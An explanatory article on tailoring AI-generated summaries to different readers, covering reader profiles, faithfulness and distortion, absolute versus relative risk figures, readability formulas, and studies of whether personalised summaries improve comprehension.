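# Tailoring AI-written summaries to the reader, and when tailoring distorts the content

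## What does it mean to tailor a summary to a reader?

Tailoring a summary means adapting its content and wording to one reader or one kind of reader. Automatic summarisation uses a computer to shorten a text while keeping what matters, and most systems have produced one summary for everybody. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also summarise the same document differently for each person who asks, such as a patient, a nurse, or the official who decides whether a health service pays for the treatment. Tailoring can leave out what readers do not need and explain what they would otherwise not understand. It can also give them a wrong idea of the original, even when every sentence in the summary is true.

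### Source, reader and goal

A summary condenses a source text and can be checked against it. In *Automatic summarising*, Karen Sparck Jones (1998) described this condensing as selection, which keeps some facts and drops others, and generalisation, which replaces several particular statements with one broad one. Both require first deciding what is important, which depends on who will read the summary and why. Sparck Jones therefore thought the general-purpose summary an illusion, and held that nobody can properly score a summary without knowing its purpose. Even the abstract of a scientific paper is written for readers who know about as much as the paper's intended audience, so it works for a fellow researcher but not for a patient.

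A reader profile is a description of the reader that the model receives along with the source. It can include the reader's role, prior knowledge, goals and interests. Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, distinguish it from the query, which is the question a person types at a given moment. In their example, a biomedical researcher and a family doctor may type the same short query about a paper on mRNA vaccines, but the researcher wants the methods and statistics, while the doctor wants the clinical implications and contraindications. The profile gives the model this missing context. Because a reader's role stays the same from one query to the next, a system can store the profile and reuse it.

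A reader's knowledge and goals are separate parts of a profile. Cécile Paris, in *Tailoring Object Descriptions to a User's Level of Expertise* (1988), counted people as knowing about a device if they knew that it exists, what it is for and how its parts achieve that purpose. Someone may understand motors but have no idea how a lift works, so labelling a reader a "beginner" or "expert" is crude. The goal is what the reader wants to do with the text, and readers who know equally much can have different goals. In Paris's example, someone who wants to buy a machine needs different facts from someone who wants to repair it. Sparck Jones listed several uses for a summary, including previewing the source, refreshing one's memory of it and replacing it. Replacement is the most demanding of these because the reader will never see what the summary left out.

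Tailoring a summary can change the selection of facts from the source, for example by dropping the ages of the people in a trial. It can also change the presentation of those facts, which includes their order, their wording (such as "dummy pill" for "placebo"), and any explanation or example that comes with them. Added explanations and examples leave less room for facts. In an 80-word summary, 20 words on what a placebo is take the place of a result.

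### One trial, three readers

An invented drug trial illustrates the difference. Researchers recruited 400 adults aged 40 to 65 and gave half of them a drug meant to prevent falls and the other half a placebo. Over a year, 15% of the drug group had a fall, compared with 20% of the placebo group. Dizziness led 6% of the drug group to stop treatment, compared with 2% of the placebo group. The researchers excluded people with kidney disease. The drug's maker paid for the trial.

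The first reader is a patient of 58 who has no medical training and wants to decide whether to take the drug:

> Out of 100 people who took this drug for a year, 15 had a fall. Out of 100 who took a dummy pill, 20 did. That is 5 fewer people in 100. Dizziness made 6 in 100 people stop taking the drug, compared with 2 in 100 who stopped taking the dummy pill. The trial did not include anyone with kidney disease, so if you have it, it's best to ask your doctor before taking the drug.

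A nurse who starts patients on the drug and sees them again a month later could use this:

> Checking for kidney disease before the first dose is important because the trial excluded people who had it. Dizziness is worth asking about at follow-up, since 6% stopped the drug because of it, compared with 2% on placebo. Over one year, 15% of participants on the drug had falls, compared with 20% on placebo. Participants were 40 to 65, so the result may not apply to older patients.

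And a budget officer wants to know what the money would buy:

> For every 20 people who take the drug for a year, about one fewer has a fall. About 6% stop because of dizziness. The evidence is a single trial of 400 adults aged 40 to 65, and the drug's maker paid for it.

All three texts include the result on falls and the dizziness, and their figures agree. They differ in what else they include. Only the budget officer learns who paid, and only the patient and the nurse learn about the kidney disease. The presentation also differs throughout. The nurse's version opens with the kidney check because the nurse has to do it first. The patient's "5 in 100" becomes "one in 20" for the budget officer because that form is easy to multiply by a price.

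### When is a tailored summary wrong?

A summary is faithful if the source supports its statements, and factual if those statements are true, whether or not the source supports them. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction in a study of one-sentence news summaries. It divides unsupported statements, which researchers call hallucinations, into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source. In the drug trial, "6% of people on the drug felt dizzy" would be intrinsic, because the source gives the share who stopped because of dizziness, and others may have felt dizzy and carried on. An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the source, and it may well be true. For example, one article in the study was about a London mayoral election and never gave the year, but a model's summary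 and the BBC journalist's own summary both correctly added "2016".

Tailoring a summary can mean adding information that isn't in the source. A patient may need to know what a placebo is, which a trial report for doctors has no reason to explain. The advice to "ask your doctor first" is also an addition. Maynez and colleagues say outside knowledge helps when a summary is written for a particular audience. They found no consensus among researchers on whether to allow it, but accepted additions that are true and improve the summary. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also says that true additions could make summaries better, but reports little work on evaluating them. Researchers had reason to distrust additions at the time, since over 90% of those that Maynez and colleagues counted (which they call "extrinsic hallucinations") were wrong. Those systems are long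 obsolete, but additions are still harder to check than supported statements, because verifying them means looking beyond the source.

A distortion is a change, addition or omission that leaves the reader with a false or seriously incomplete idea of the source. Every summary leaves something out, so an omission counts as a distortion only if it misleads the reader or withholds something the reader needs. The same omission can therefore be harmless in one version and serious in another. A budget officer comparing the drug's cost per fall prevented with that of an exercise class loses little if the summary doesn't mention that the trial excluded people with kidney disease. A nurse whose summary leaves this out may start a patient with kidney disease on the drug, believing that the trial covered such patients, even though every sentence in the summary is faithful to the source. The omission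 would also mislead the budget officer if they went on to forecast the drug's total benefit for everyone at risk of falling, because the forecast would include people with kidney disease, whom the trial never studied.

Wording can do similar damage. If the share of people who fall drops from 20% to 15%, the absolute reduction is 5 percentage points and the relative reduction is a quarter. "Cuts falls by a quarter" and "5 fewer people in 100 fall" are both faithful, but they leave different impressions because the size of a quarter depends on the starting figure. A drop from 4% to 3% is also a reduction of a quarter, but it is only 1 percentage point.

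Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, tested how well readers understood risks presented in each form. BBC News ran a story on mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment in two versions, one reporting a 50% lower risk and the other reporting risks of 9 people in 100 against 19 in 100. The analysis covered 1,093 readers who answered questions afterwards. Those who had seen only the relative figure and had to estimate the absolute risks had a median error of 11 points on the higher risk and 6 on the lower. Their estimates fell on both sides of the true figures, so the median estimate was close to correct even though individual estimates were often far off. Readers who had seen the absolute figures only had to remember them, and their median error was zero. Readers rated the absolute version as interesting and as easy to understand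 as the relative one.

Relative figures also bias decisions toward treatment. The systematic reviews behind *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* found that people who saw relative figures thought a treatment was more effective and were more likely to choose it. Professional training does not remove this bias. In an earlier study described by Farmer and colleagues, 94% of doctors agreed that a drug was effective when they saw the relative reduction in deaths, and 68% agreed when they saw the same result in absolute terms. *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding* found that most dentists misread a treatment's benefit in either form, though slightly more answered correctly with absolute numbers. Knowing that a reader is a health professional is therefore a poor reason to give only the relative figure.

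In *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, Brown and de Barra (2023) collect devices of this sort from health websites and argue that they can be less than honest even when the figures are accurate. In what they call mismatched reporting, a writer gives the benefit in relative terms and the harm in absolute ones. A writer could accurately report that the drug in the invented trial "cuts falls by a quarter, and only 4 more people in 100 stop because of dizziness". With the formats swapped, the report would be just as accurate but make the drug look bad: "triples the number who stop because of dizziness, and spares only 5 people in 100 a fall".

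Their list also includes failing to mention uncertainty, a fault all three example summaries share. With 200 people in each group, the result is 30 people with a fall against 40. If the drug had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, in roughly one trial in five. The source gives no margin of error, so the summaries are faithful to it and repeat its omission. A model could have calculated the margin from the source's numbers. Maynez and colleagues would not call that a hallucination, since their definition excludes anything that follows from the document.

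### From user models to prompts

Programs wrote for particular readers long before neural networks could write fluently. They typically drew on a database of facts and a user model, the forerunner of the reader profile, which recorded what the reader knew. Earlier programs had used this model mainly to give more or less detail. Paris suspected that human writers do something else, and compared descriptions of the same devices in adult and junior encyclopedias, along with car manuals for mechanics and for novices. The encyclopedia entries on the telephone gave less knowledgeable readers different facts, not just fewer. An adult entry listed the parts, starting with the transmitter and receiver, then the diaphragm, the carbon chamber and so on. A junior entry described the sound's path from the speaker's mouth to the diaphragm, into a varying electric current, and down the line to the receiver.

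Paris's program, TAILOR, reproduced that choice. Its user model listed the objects the reader knew and the basic concepts, such as electricity, that the reader understood. If the reader knew an object, or the general type it belonged to, TAILOR described its parts; otherwise it explained how the object works. For a reader who knew loudspeakers but not microphones, it listed the parts of a telephone but, at the transmitter, switched to explaining how a voice makes the current vary. After each description, it added the objects it had just described to the user model. Paris took these rules from writers' practice and acknowledged that determining exactly when to switch would need psychological experiments.

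Hospital reports on premature babies became a common example of how readers' goals differ. Suppose a record shows that a baby is on morphine, has brief drops in heart rate, has a normal temperature and is crying. A doctor choosing a treatment most needs to know about the heart rate. A parent will care more about the morphine and the crying, and neither learns much from the normal temperature. The BabyTalk project built working systems for such readers. *Generating Affective Natural Language for Parents of Neonatal Infants* (Mahamood and Reiter, 2011) includes a nurse's report and a parents' report from the same baby's record. The nurse's report lists confirmed bacterial sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, among the current problems. In the parents' report, which doesn't mention sepsis, the baby is "stable", has gained weight, needs less oxygen and takes more milk, which is "a reassuring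 development". By design, the program described a trend to parents only if it was good or steady, and otherwise gave only the current value.

Thirteen people who had once had a baby in neonatal care compared the reassuring style with a plainer one for ten imagined cases. They preferred the reassuring style 80% of the time in the more stressful cases and 87% in the less stressful ones. Mahamood and Reiter had planned to use it only for parents under high predicted stress, but dropped the stress prediction after this result. The style suited parents as a group, and adjusting it to each parent's state of mind added nothing. But the comparison measured preferences and ratings, not whether parents came away with a true picture of the baby's condition. Leaving the infection out of the report does little harm if a doctor has already told the parent about it, but a parent who relies on the report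 alone could badly misjudge how ill the child is.

Researchers working on summarising existing texts tailored summaries to the reader's question before they tailored them to the individual reader. *Overview of DUC 2005* (Dang) describes a public test that the US standards agency NIST ran in 2005 with 31 participating groups. Their systems had to answer 50 complex requests for information, each from 25 to 50 newspaper articles and in no more than 250 words. Each request stated one preference, for a "general" or a "specific" answer. Many systems ignored this preference, and those that used it favoured sentences with proper names when the user wanted specifics.

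With a language model, the reader profile is ordinary prose in the prompt. Anyone can write that the reader is a nurse in a falls clinic and ask for a summary for that reader. Telling the model to be the nurse is a different instruction. Some chat assistants also build a profile from notes on earlier conversations, much as TAILOR added to its user model, though users may not know what the notes contain. Language models are far more flexible than TAILOR but harder to inspect. TAILOR could pick unsuitable facts, but it took each one from its database under a rule that anyone could read. A language model follows no such rule when it selects facts from the source and adds others from its training, and the finished summary doesn't show which facts it left out.

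## Can a model write at the level a reader needs?

Knowledge-level fit is how well a text's vocabulary, detail and explanation match what the reader already knows. Experiments on reading and teaching have found that extra explanation can leave knowledgeable readers with a poorer understanding, as well as taking up their time. So explaining everything, including the word "placebo", may not be the safest choice for a nurse, even though she could skip what is familiar.

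### Why one text doesn't suit everyone

Remembering a text is easier than understanding what it describes. Kintsch and Rawson's *Comprehension* gives the example of an instructional text explaining that blood flows from the heart's upper chambers to the lower ones through valves, which open in one direction like trapdoors. A reader could repeat these sentences and know they are about valves without being able to work out anything else about how the heart functions. That requires what psychologists call a situation model, in this case a mental picture of the chambers and the walls between them. Readers have to supply part of this picture from what they already know.

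A writer can leave less for the reader to fill in by making the text more coherent, which means stating how its ideas connect and explaining its terms. *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition* (Long, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) used plot summaries of *Star Trek* episodes in two versions. The more coherent version gave each character's full name and role and defined terms such as "warp drive". The less coherent one called the same man "Geordi", "LaForge" and "the chief engineer" without explaining that these were one person. A fan would hardly notice, but a newcomer might think they were three different characters.

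McNamara et al. (1996), in *Are Good Texts Always Better*, tested who benefits from this help. In their first experiment, junior high school students did better with the more coherent and more explanatory versions of a biology text. The second experiment used four versions of a text that differed in how clearly they connected neighbouring sentences and signalled the overall topic. Students who knew little about the subject did better with a coherent text. Those who knew a lot did better with the least coherent one, but only on tasks that required a situation model, such as drawing inferences and solving problems. Kalyuga (2007) notes in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* that both groups did better with the fuller version on questions about what the text had stated.

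Help that benefits beginners can stop working, or even do harm, as they learn more. This is called the expertise reversal effect, and Kalyuga reviews dozens of comparisons from teaching. In one experiment, trainees studied electrical wiring diagrams with or without explanatory text inside the diagram. At first, the explanations raised scores on a fault-finding test by 1.89 standard deviations, a very large effect. After intensive training, the trainees did better without them, by 0.88 standard deviations. Other experiments compared definitions placed directly above unfamiliar words with a glossary at the end of the text. Fifth-grade pupils understood the text better with the definitions above the words, while university students understood it better with the glossary. A model summarising a drug trial has much the same choice about where to define a word like "placebo".

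The reversal has two explanations, which lead to different advice. Kalyuga attributes it to working memory, which can hold only a few new items at once. Experts reading an explanation of something they already know have to match it against their own knowledge, which leaves less capacity for what is new. If that is right, a summary for experts should drop the definitions but can keep its reasoning explicit. McNamara et al. instead think that knowledgeable readers learn more when they have to infer unstated connections, which would mean leaving out some of the reasoning too. Editing Research's *How Less Clarity Could Improve Active Processing* (2022) takes up this idea and suggests that educational texts might use fewer words like "therefore". That may suit a student, but a doctor reading a summary before prescribing a drug has little reason to practice working out the connections and might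 infer the wrong ones. For experts, cutting familiar definitions is safer than cutting reasoning.

The evidence for leaving gaps is also mixed. Long and colleagues point out that in some comparisons from McNamara's own experiments, coherence had no effect on the tasks that required a situation model, and in others it affected only the knowledgeable readers. *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect*, a later study by McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues, including McNamara, found no overall effect of coherence in a preliminary analysis, although prior knowledge clearly mattered. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because an overall average could hide opposite effects on novices and experts.

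Experts don't always do better with less help. In a chemistry simulation that Kalyuga describes, adding pictures to the numbers helped novices but hindered more knowledgeable students when the material covered two properties of a gas at a time. When it covered three, the pictures helped everyone. Even a specialist may need explanations if a paper is difficult enough.

### What readability formulas measure

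Readability formulas estimate the difficulty of a text from features that a computer can count. Kincaid and colleagues derived the Flesch-Kincaid grade in 1975 for US Navy personnel. It uses the average length of sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The result is a US school grade, where grade 4 is for children of about ten and grade 12 is the last year of high school.

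The invented drug trial excluded people with kidney disease. In a medical journal, this might read "Participants with renal impairment were ineligible for enrolment", which has 8 words and 20 syllables. Its grade is 0.39 × 8 + 11.8 × 2.5 − 15.59 = 17.0, or postgraduate level. The patient's version, "The trial did not include anyone with kidney disease", has 9 words and 15 syllables, for a grade of 7.6. The formula ranks the two sensibly here, because the patient's version really is easier to read.

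But the length of words and sentences doesn't show what a reader has to know already. Suppose the report also said "The trial was blind." Every word is common, and the grade is 0.7, which is about right for a six-year-old. But someone who has never met the term wouldn't learn that participants didn't know which pill they were taking. A sentence that explains this, such as "People in the trial did not know whether they were taking the drug or the dummy pill," gets a worse grade of 6.3.

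The formula also penalises connections between ideas. "Ask your doctor first if you have kidney disease, because the trial did not include anyone who had it" has a grade of 8.6. Deleting "because" and starting a new sentence there halves the grade to 4.3, but the patient then has to work out how the two sentences are related. Editing a summary just to lower its grade may therefore remove the connections that helped the less knowledgeable students in McNamara et al.'s experiment. The grade also doesn't measure accuracy, since it would stay the same if a summary swapped the results for two drugs with equally long names.

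### Explanations for three levels of schooling

In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could write for adults with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. They collected 13,392 questions such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" For 400 of them, they had people judge three GPT-4 answers, one for each level. The prompt told the model to act as an expert explaining the answer to a reader at that level.

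The judges, playing the role of an educator, read each explanation without knowing its intended level and chose the level it suited best. Three people judged each explanation, and the majority decided. Their choice matched the intended level only about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three levels. They placed most explanations at high-school level.

Joshi and colleagues also searched the web by hand for explanations of 40 questions, and the match for those was 79%. They took elementary explanations from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, high-school ones from blogs and other pages for the general public, and graduate ones from research papers. These sources differ greatly in style, and the researchers kept only the explanations they thought best. The result therefore shows that judges can tell the levels apart when the differences are large, but not that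 a person writing all three versions would do as well.

The prompt may also have made it harder for the judges to recognise which level GPT-4 was writing for. The model tended to add details such as "playing in the park" to its elementary explanations, and the researchers told it to avoid ornament so that it would adapt the knowledge and not just the style. Such details could have revealed the level without making the explanations easier to understand.

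GPT-4 did change its writing between levels. From the elementary to the graduate version, the average explanation grew from about 5 sentences to 8, and the share of words outside a list of the 2,000 most common rose from 43% to 55%. Average sentence length hardly changed, rising from 18 words to 20. Joshi and colleagues report Flesch reading ease, an older formula that uses the same two averages as the grade. Their scores convert to about grade 10 for the elementary version, 12 for high school and 13 for graduate. They define elementary school as ending at grade 4 and graduate school as following a bachelor's degree, so only the high-school version was close to its target. The three smaller models they measured had similar problems matching the target levels, and one, a small version of DeepSeek R1, wrote at almost the same level for all three audiences.

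More surprisingly, judges placed some explanations meant for high-school or graduate readers at elementary level. The questions behind these explanations resembled posts on Explain Like I'm Five more closely than the other questions did. Joshi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had been trained on so many simple answers to such questions that it gave a simple answer whatever level the prompt specified.

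Even an explanation at the right level may teach the reader nothing. In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues recruited adults from each educational group and showed them GPT-4 explanations that the judges had placed at the intended level. An explanation counted as informative if it introduced a concept new to the reader and connected it to something they already knew. For people with graduate degrees in physics, only 19% of the questions had an informative explanation at their own level. This test is hard to pass with experts, since a physicist may already know why the sky is blue and learn nothing from even an excellent answer. But by the same test, the explanations from the web were informative about a fifth more often on average.

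These experiments used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models. The 50% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would write at the right level today.

### Medical summaries for four kinds of reader

A summary has to stay with its source, whereas a model answering a question can choose its facts. *PERCS* (Salvi, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) collects 500 medical abstracts with four summaries of each, for a layperson, a pre-medical student, a researcher from another field and a medical expert. GPT-4 drafted the summaries, then two physicians checked all 2,000 against the abstracts and corrected errors such as wrong definitions, missing findings and language that didn't suit the reader.

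One of the abstracts describes 11 children who had bacterial infections but low blood levels of C-reactive protein, which the liver produces in response to inflammation. The expert summary gives the level as below 1.0 mg/dL and lists six boys and five girls. The layperson's summary explains why doctors measure the protein, and describes the levels as "surprisingly low" and the children as "a mix of boys and girls".

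The lay summaries were the longest, averaging 271 words compared with 166 for experts, partly because they added definitions and background and partly because the prompts allowed 350 words for a layperson and only 250 for an expert. On the Coleman-Liau index, another formula that gives a school grade, the lay summaries averaged 10.5 and the expert ones 17.2. The lay average was close to the level requested, since the prompt told GPT-4 to write as a biology teacher for tenth-grade students.

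The summaries for pre-medical students and outside researchers were much more alike, averaging 243 and 246 words, with reading grade levels of 14.3 and 14.6. These readers differ more in what they know than in how much they know. A pre-medical student knows some biology, while an engineer may know none but be used to reading about study design. Paris had objected to sorting readers into beginners and experts for the same reason. Readability formulas can't measure whether each summary explained what its reader didn't know.

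All these figures describe summaries that physicians had already corrected. Salvi and colleagues don't report how many of GPT-4's drafts contained errors, so we can't tell how often it produced a good summary unaided. They also tested four other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, by measuring how closely the models' summaries resembled the corrected ones. They recommend adding three example summaries to the prompt, though for lay summaries the gains were small and inconsistent. Having a model criticise and revise its own draft helped little.

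The corrected summaries began as GPT-4 drafts, so a model could raise these scores just by writing like GPT-4. The published tables also contain identical readability figures for many of the pre-medical and expert summaries. This is probably a copying error, and it makes those figures useless for checking whether the models wrote differently for the two readers.

The lay summaries that Salvi and colleagues print as examples are more informative than the scores. They are based on an abstract about pregabalin, an epilepsy drug that caused mild problems with thinking in healthy volunteers. Mistral's model explained the volunteers' complaints in plain words but kept "p < 0.01", "titration" and "Class I evidence", which few laypeople would understand. GPT-4o's summary is easier to read, but both summaries wrongly describe epilepsy drugs in general as treatments for seizures and chronic pain. The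 abstract says this only of pregabalin. Correcting the mistake would not have made either summary harder to read.

### Writing for another research field

Two readers can be equally expert and still expect different things from a text. In *Research Borderlands*, Bhatt, August and Antoniak (2025) interviewed ten researchers who publish in more than one field about how they rewrite a paper for a new audience. Some changes concerned vocabulary. One researcher doesn't define RoBERTa, a language model, at conferences on language processing because everyone there knows it. Nine of the ten said they also change which contribution they emphasise. They might present a new method as the paper's main achievement in one field and as a way of reaching a finding in another.

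Bhatt and colleagues then analysed the introductions of papers from 11 communities within computer science and asked five language models to adapt introductions from one community to another. They scored how typical the words in each introduction were of the target community. By this measure, the models almost always brought the vocabulary closer to that of the target community.

Most other features changed in the same direction regardless of the target. Introductions became shorter and harder to read, mentioned fewer tables and figures, and contained slightly more numerical evidence. Machine-learning introductions average 695 words, versus 602 in the other communities, so adapting an introduction for machine learning should usually make it longer. On a random sample, a GPT model instead cut an average of 364 words. The emphasis that interviewees considered important barely changed, although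 the researchers measured it by searching for specific words and may have missed subtler changes.

Using the right terms is therefore weak evidence that a model has adapted the rest of a text. But the five models, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, all date from 2024 or earlier, and none received examples of the target community's writing. The experiment can't show which failures a fuller prompt would have fixed.

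## Does tailoring help readers, and what does it cost in accuracy?

Testing whether tailoring helps means giving comparable people either tailored or untailored texts and measuring what they do or understand afterwards. Researchers in Aberdeen ran a large trial of this kind two decades before ChatGPT.

### Tailored letters to smokers

The STOP program wrote letters encouraging people to give up smoking. Smokers filled in a four-page questionnaire about their habit, what they liked and disliked about it, and whether they meant to quit. STOP sorted them into seven categories, based on how ready they were to stop and whether their dislikes outweighed their likes, and then chose paragraphs to match. Reiter, Robertson and colleagues reprint one of the letters in *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System*. It went to a woman who found that smoking helped with stress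 and who feared gaining weight. The letter covers both concerns and lists points in her favour, such as having once stopped for more than a month.

*Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters* (Lennox, Osman and colleagues, 2001) reports a trial that randomly assigned 2,553 smokers to receive a tailored letter, an untailored letter or just a note of thanks. STOP, the computer system that generated the tailored letters, also produced the untailored one from a blank questionnaire, and the researchers tidied it up by hand. Both letters therefore drew on the same expert text. Six months later, the researchers asked who had quit and tested the saliva of those who said they had. The tests confirmed that 3.5% of people sent a tailored letter had quit, compared with 4.4% of those sent an untailored letter and 2.6% of those sent only the note of thanks.

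Thirty people quit after getting the tailored letter and 37 after getting the other one. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the trial doesn't show that tailoring did harm. But it also gave no sign that tailoring helped more people quit, and Reiter, Robertson and Osman called their later paper about it *Lessons from a failure* (2003). The one encouraging result was that, among heavy smokers who had not quit, those who got a tailored letter were more likely to have moved closer to trying than those who got no letter.

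The trial couldn't show why tailoring failed, but Reiter and colleagues give four possible reasons. A letter may work simply because it comes from the doctor. Four pages of multiple-choice answers may reveal too little about a person's life. The rules for choosing paragraphs may have been wrong. Or the letters may have worked for some groups, such as heavy smokers, that were too small for the trial to detect an effect.

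Some direct evidence suggests that STOP's rules were wrong. The untailored letter gave everyone practical advice, such as picking a day to stop and getting rid of the ashtrays. STOP included such advice in only about a third of the tailored letters, because its rules followed a psychological theory that people who are not ready to quit need motivation first. The most common complaint about the content of the tailored letters was that they had too little practical advice. If the theory was wrong, tailoring removed something useful from most of the letters. A language model can also leave out useful information if it wrongly predicts what a nurse or a patient wants to know.

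A later English trial had a better result. According to NIHR Evidence's *Personalised letters and a taster session help double attendance*, smokers who received a letter about their own health risks went to stop-smoking services twice as often as those who received a standard letter advertising the service. However, the personalised letter also invited smokers to a taster session, which may explain much of the difference.

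### What simpler versions leave out

Quitting smoking is hard, and a letter may not be able to help much. Making a summary easy to understand is a simpler task. In *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) tested whether simpler summaries suit everyone or only newcomers to a topic. They made three summaries of each of ten research papers that had been popular on Reddit's science forum. The most complex consisted of sentences from the paper itself, and the other two were for college-educated adults and high-school students. In each of three studies, about 200 people read summaries of three papers, one at each level.

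In the first study, a science writer wrote the simpler versions. People who had never heard of a topic rated the simplest version 1.5 points easier to read than the paper's own sentences, on a five-point scale, and were 1.2 points more confident that they understood it. People who knew the topic best rated all three versions about the same. The pattern was similar in the second study, where GPT-3 wrote the simpler versions. August and colleagues did not test comprehension, so their results for "understanding" show only how confident readers felt.

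The simpler versions were easier partly because they contained less information. August and colleagues counted the separate facts in the most complex version and checked how many appeared in the others. The science writer's simplest version kept 48% of them and GPT-3's kept 42%. Findings were left out most often, and the writer explained that the simplest version covered only the most important finding.

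To avoid this loss, the third study used GPT-3.5 to rewrite the paper's text one sentence at a time, with instructions to explain details instead of removing them. The simplest version kept 98% of the facts but averaged 1,005 words, compared with 483 in the original. Newcomers found it only 0.4 points easier than the original, and readers with more knowledge found it no easier. A newcomer could therefore have a short, easy text with half the facts or a nearly complete one about twice as long as the original, and much of the benefit came from the short text.

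Simple versions had another drawback for readers who already knew the topic. Each summary had five sections that stayed closed until the reader clicked on them. The most knowledgeable readers opened 0.7 fewer sections in the simplest version than in the most complex one in the first study, and 0.9 fewer in the second. August and colleagues warn that people most often skipped the section on the summarized study's limitations.

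This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Limitations made up 25% of the skipped sections, compared with the 20% expected if readers skipped all five sections equally often. The first study's figure also comes from just 26 readings by knowledgeable people, split across three versions. In the third study, the only significant difference was that moderately knowledgeable readers skipped more of the middle version, which doesn't fit the idea that simple text puts them off.

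Simplifying also introduced errors. Of the 120 passages that GPT-3 wrote for the second study, 14 contained incorrect information, and a researcher replaced them before anyone else read them. A year later, the researchers found no factual errors in GPT-3.5's passages. Newer models may lose little accuracy by writing more simply. In *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients' Questions*, experts found no significant difference in accuracy or completeness between leaflets on eye diseases that chatbots wrote at a seventh-grade level and leaflets they wrote without a specified level.

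### Asking questions before reading

August and colleagues adapted texts to broad levels of education. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, adapted them to individuals and tested readers' comprehension as well as their opinions. Fifty American adults with no medical training each read six plain-language summaries of systematic reviews on topics such as diabetes, stroke and depression. The reviews came from Cochrane, an organisation that pools the evidence on medical treatments.

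The first three summaries were Cochrane's published ones, written by each review's authors or editors. For the other three, each participant first asked a chatbot at least three questions about the review's abstract. A language model then used the conversation to write a summary for that participant, without seeing Cochrane's. After each summary, participants answered comprehension questions with three options, any number of which could be right, and rated the summary from 1 to 5 on nine qualities.

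Average comprehension was 9.03 out of 12 (75%) with the expert summaries and 9.83 (82%) with the personalised ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.21 to 1.39 points, so the true gain could be very small or nearly twice the observed 0.8 points. Twenty-seven people did better with the personalised summaries and 13 did worse. All nine ratings also rose. The largest rise, from 3.82 to 4.27, was for how well the summary explained unfamiliar concepts.

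It's hard to know how much of this gain came from tailoring. Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice could have helped with the later ones, although scores didn't climb steadily within either half. Participants had also discussed the review with a chatbot before reading the personalised summary, and may have learned the answers there. The personalised summaries were shorter, averaging 285 words against 398, and differed in author and style. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison may not isolate the effect of personalisation.

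A more serious problem is that the researchers' published prompt gave the model the comprehension questions. It told the model to include enough information for a careful reader to work out every correct answer, and to avoid statements that would support a wrong one. The experts who wrote the Cochrane summaries had neither the questions nor these instructions. Their summaries did contain the answers, because the researchers had required questions that a reader could answer from them. But answers are easier to find in a shorter text written around the test, and this alone might explain a gain of less than one point in 12.

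A better comparison would change only whose needs the text was fitted to. Munduku (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, did this with six-sentence explanations of why someone might enjoy a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop or a concert. The sentences covered matters such as price, travel and availability, and only their order changed. Beforehand, 122 participants wrote down how they understood four other offers, including a phone plan and a cleaning service. Software measured which kinds of information each person had focused on and put the sentences about those first.

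Participants read four explanations. One was in their own order, one in an order based on a stranger's profile, one in an order based on the average of everyone else's profiles, and one in an order that a small language model chose after seeing the reader's profile. After each text disappeared, they answered two questions about it. They got 86.5% right with their own order, 73.0% with the language model's, 66.0% with the stranger's and 63.9% with the average.

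The sentences were identical, so extra explanation or a better writer can't account for the difference. This is better evidence than Chan and colleagues' that fitting a text to a particular person can help. Reordering sentences also can't add a false claim or drop a fact. But a gain of 20 percentage points is surprisingly large for rearranging six short sentences, and each percentage depends on only two questions per person. The experiment needs repeating, preferably with summaries of more difficult material than a concert listing.

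Even if tailoring works, it isn't clear which facts about a reader a model needs. Chan and colleagues checked whether education, health literacy, age, sex or familiarity with the topic predicted who gained from the personalised summaries, and none did. They also tested for correlations between 18 background variables and six outcomes, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests. However, a sample of 50 can easily miss moderate effects. The participants were also probably better at reading health information than most Americans, and the sample included only those who finished the study, out of 83 who began. Still, these results give little support to the common practice of filling a profile with whatever demographic facts are available.

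### Liking a text and understanding it

Chan and colleagues' participants liked the personalised summaries more and understood them better on average, but the people who gave the highest ratings did not have the highest comprehension scores. The correlation between ratings and comprehension was never stronger than 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With 50 people, a true correlation of about 0.3 could have gone undetected, but even that would make ratings a poor substitute for a test. Participants also rated the personalised summaries as more faithful to the abstract, though people without medical training probably couldn't judge this.

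Other studies have found the same gap. In Lennox and colleagues' trial, smokers sent a tailored letter were more likely to remember it than those sent an untailored one (64% against 46%) and to have kept it (29% against 19%), but they were no more likely to quit. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Yue Guo and others in which readers rated plain-language summaries by language models about as highly as human ones but understood them less well. Munduku describes research by Tintarev and Masthoff in which personalised explanations of recommendations left people more satisfied but made their decisions worse. A company that tunes its summaries to user ratings could therefore make them more popular without making them more useful.

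Thirteen participants did worse with personalised summaries. Eight of them dropped by a single point, which means little. Chan and colleagues read the chatbot conversations of the five who dropped further. One person had asked about a review of programmes to improve health in childcare centres. The chatbot described what such programmes often include, which made them sound promising, but the review had found little or no effect on children's diet or physical activity. The participant then chose answers opposite to the review's conclusions.

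Another person asked only for definitions of clinical scales and types of antidepressant, then lost three points by missing questions about the treatments' results and side effects. A third was reading about acetylcysteine and carbocysteine, two drugs that loosen mucus. The chatbot emphasised that the drugs were recommended for children over two. When the test asked which children the safety concerns applied to, the participant chose that group instead of children under two.

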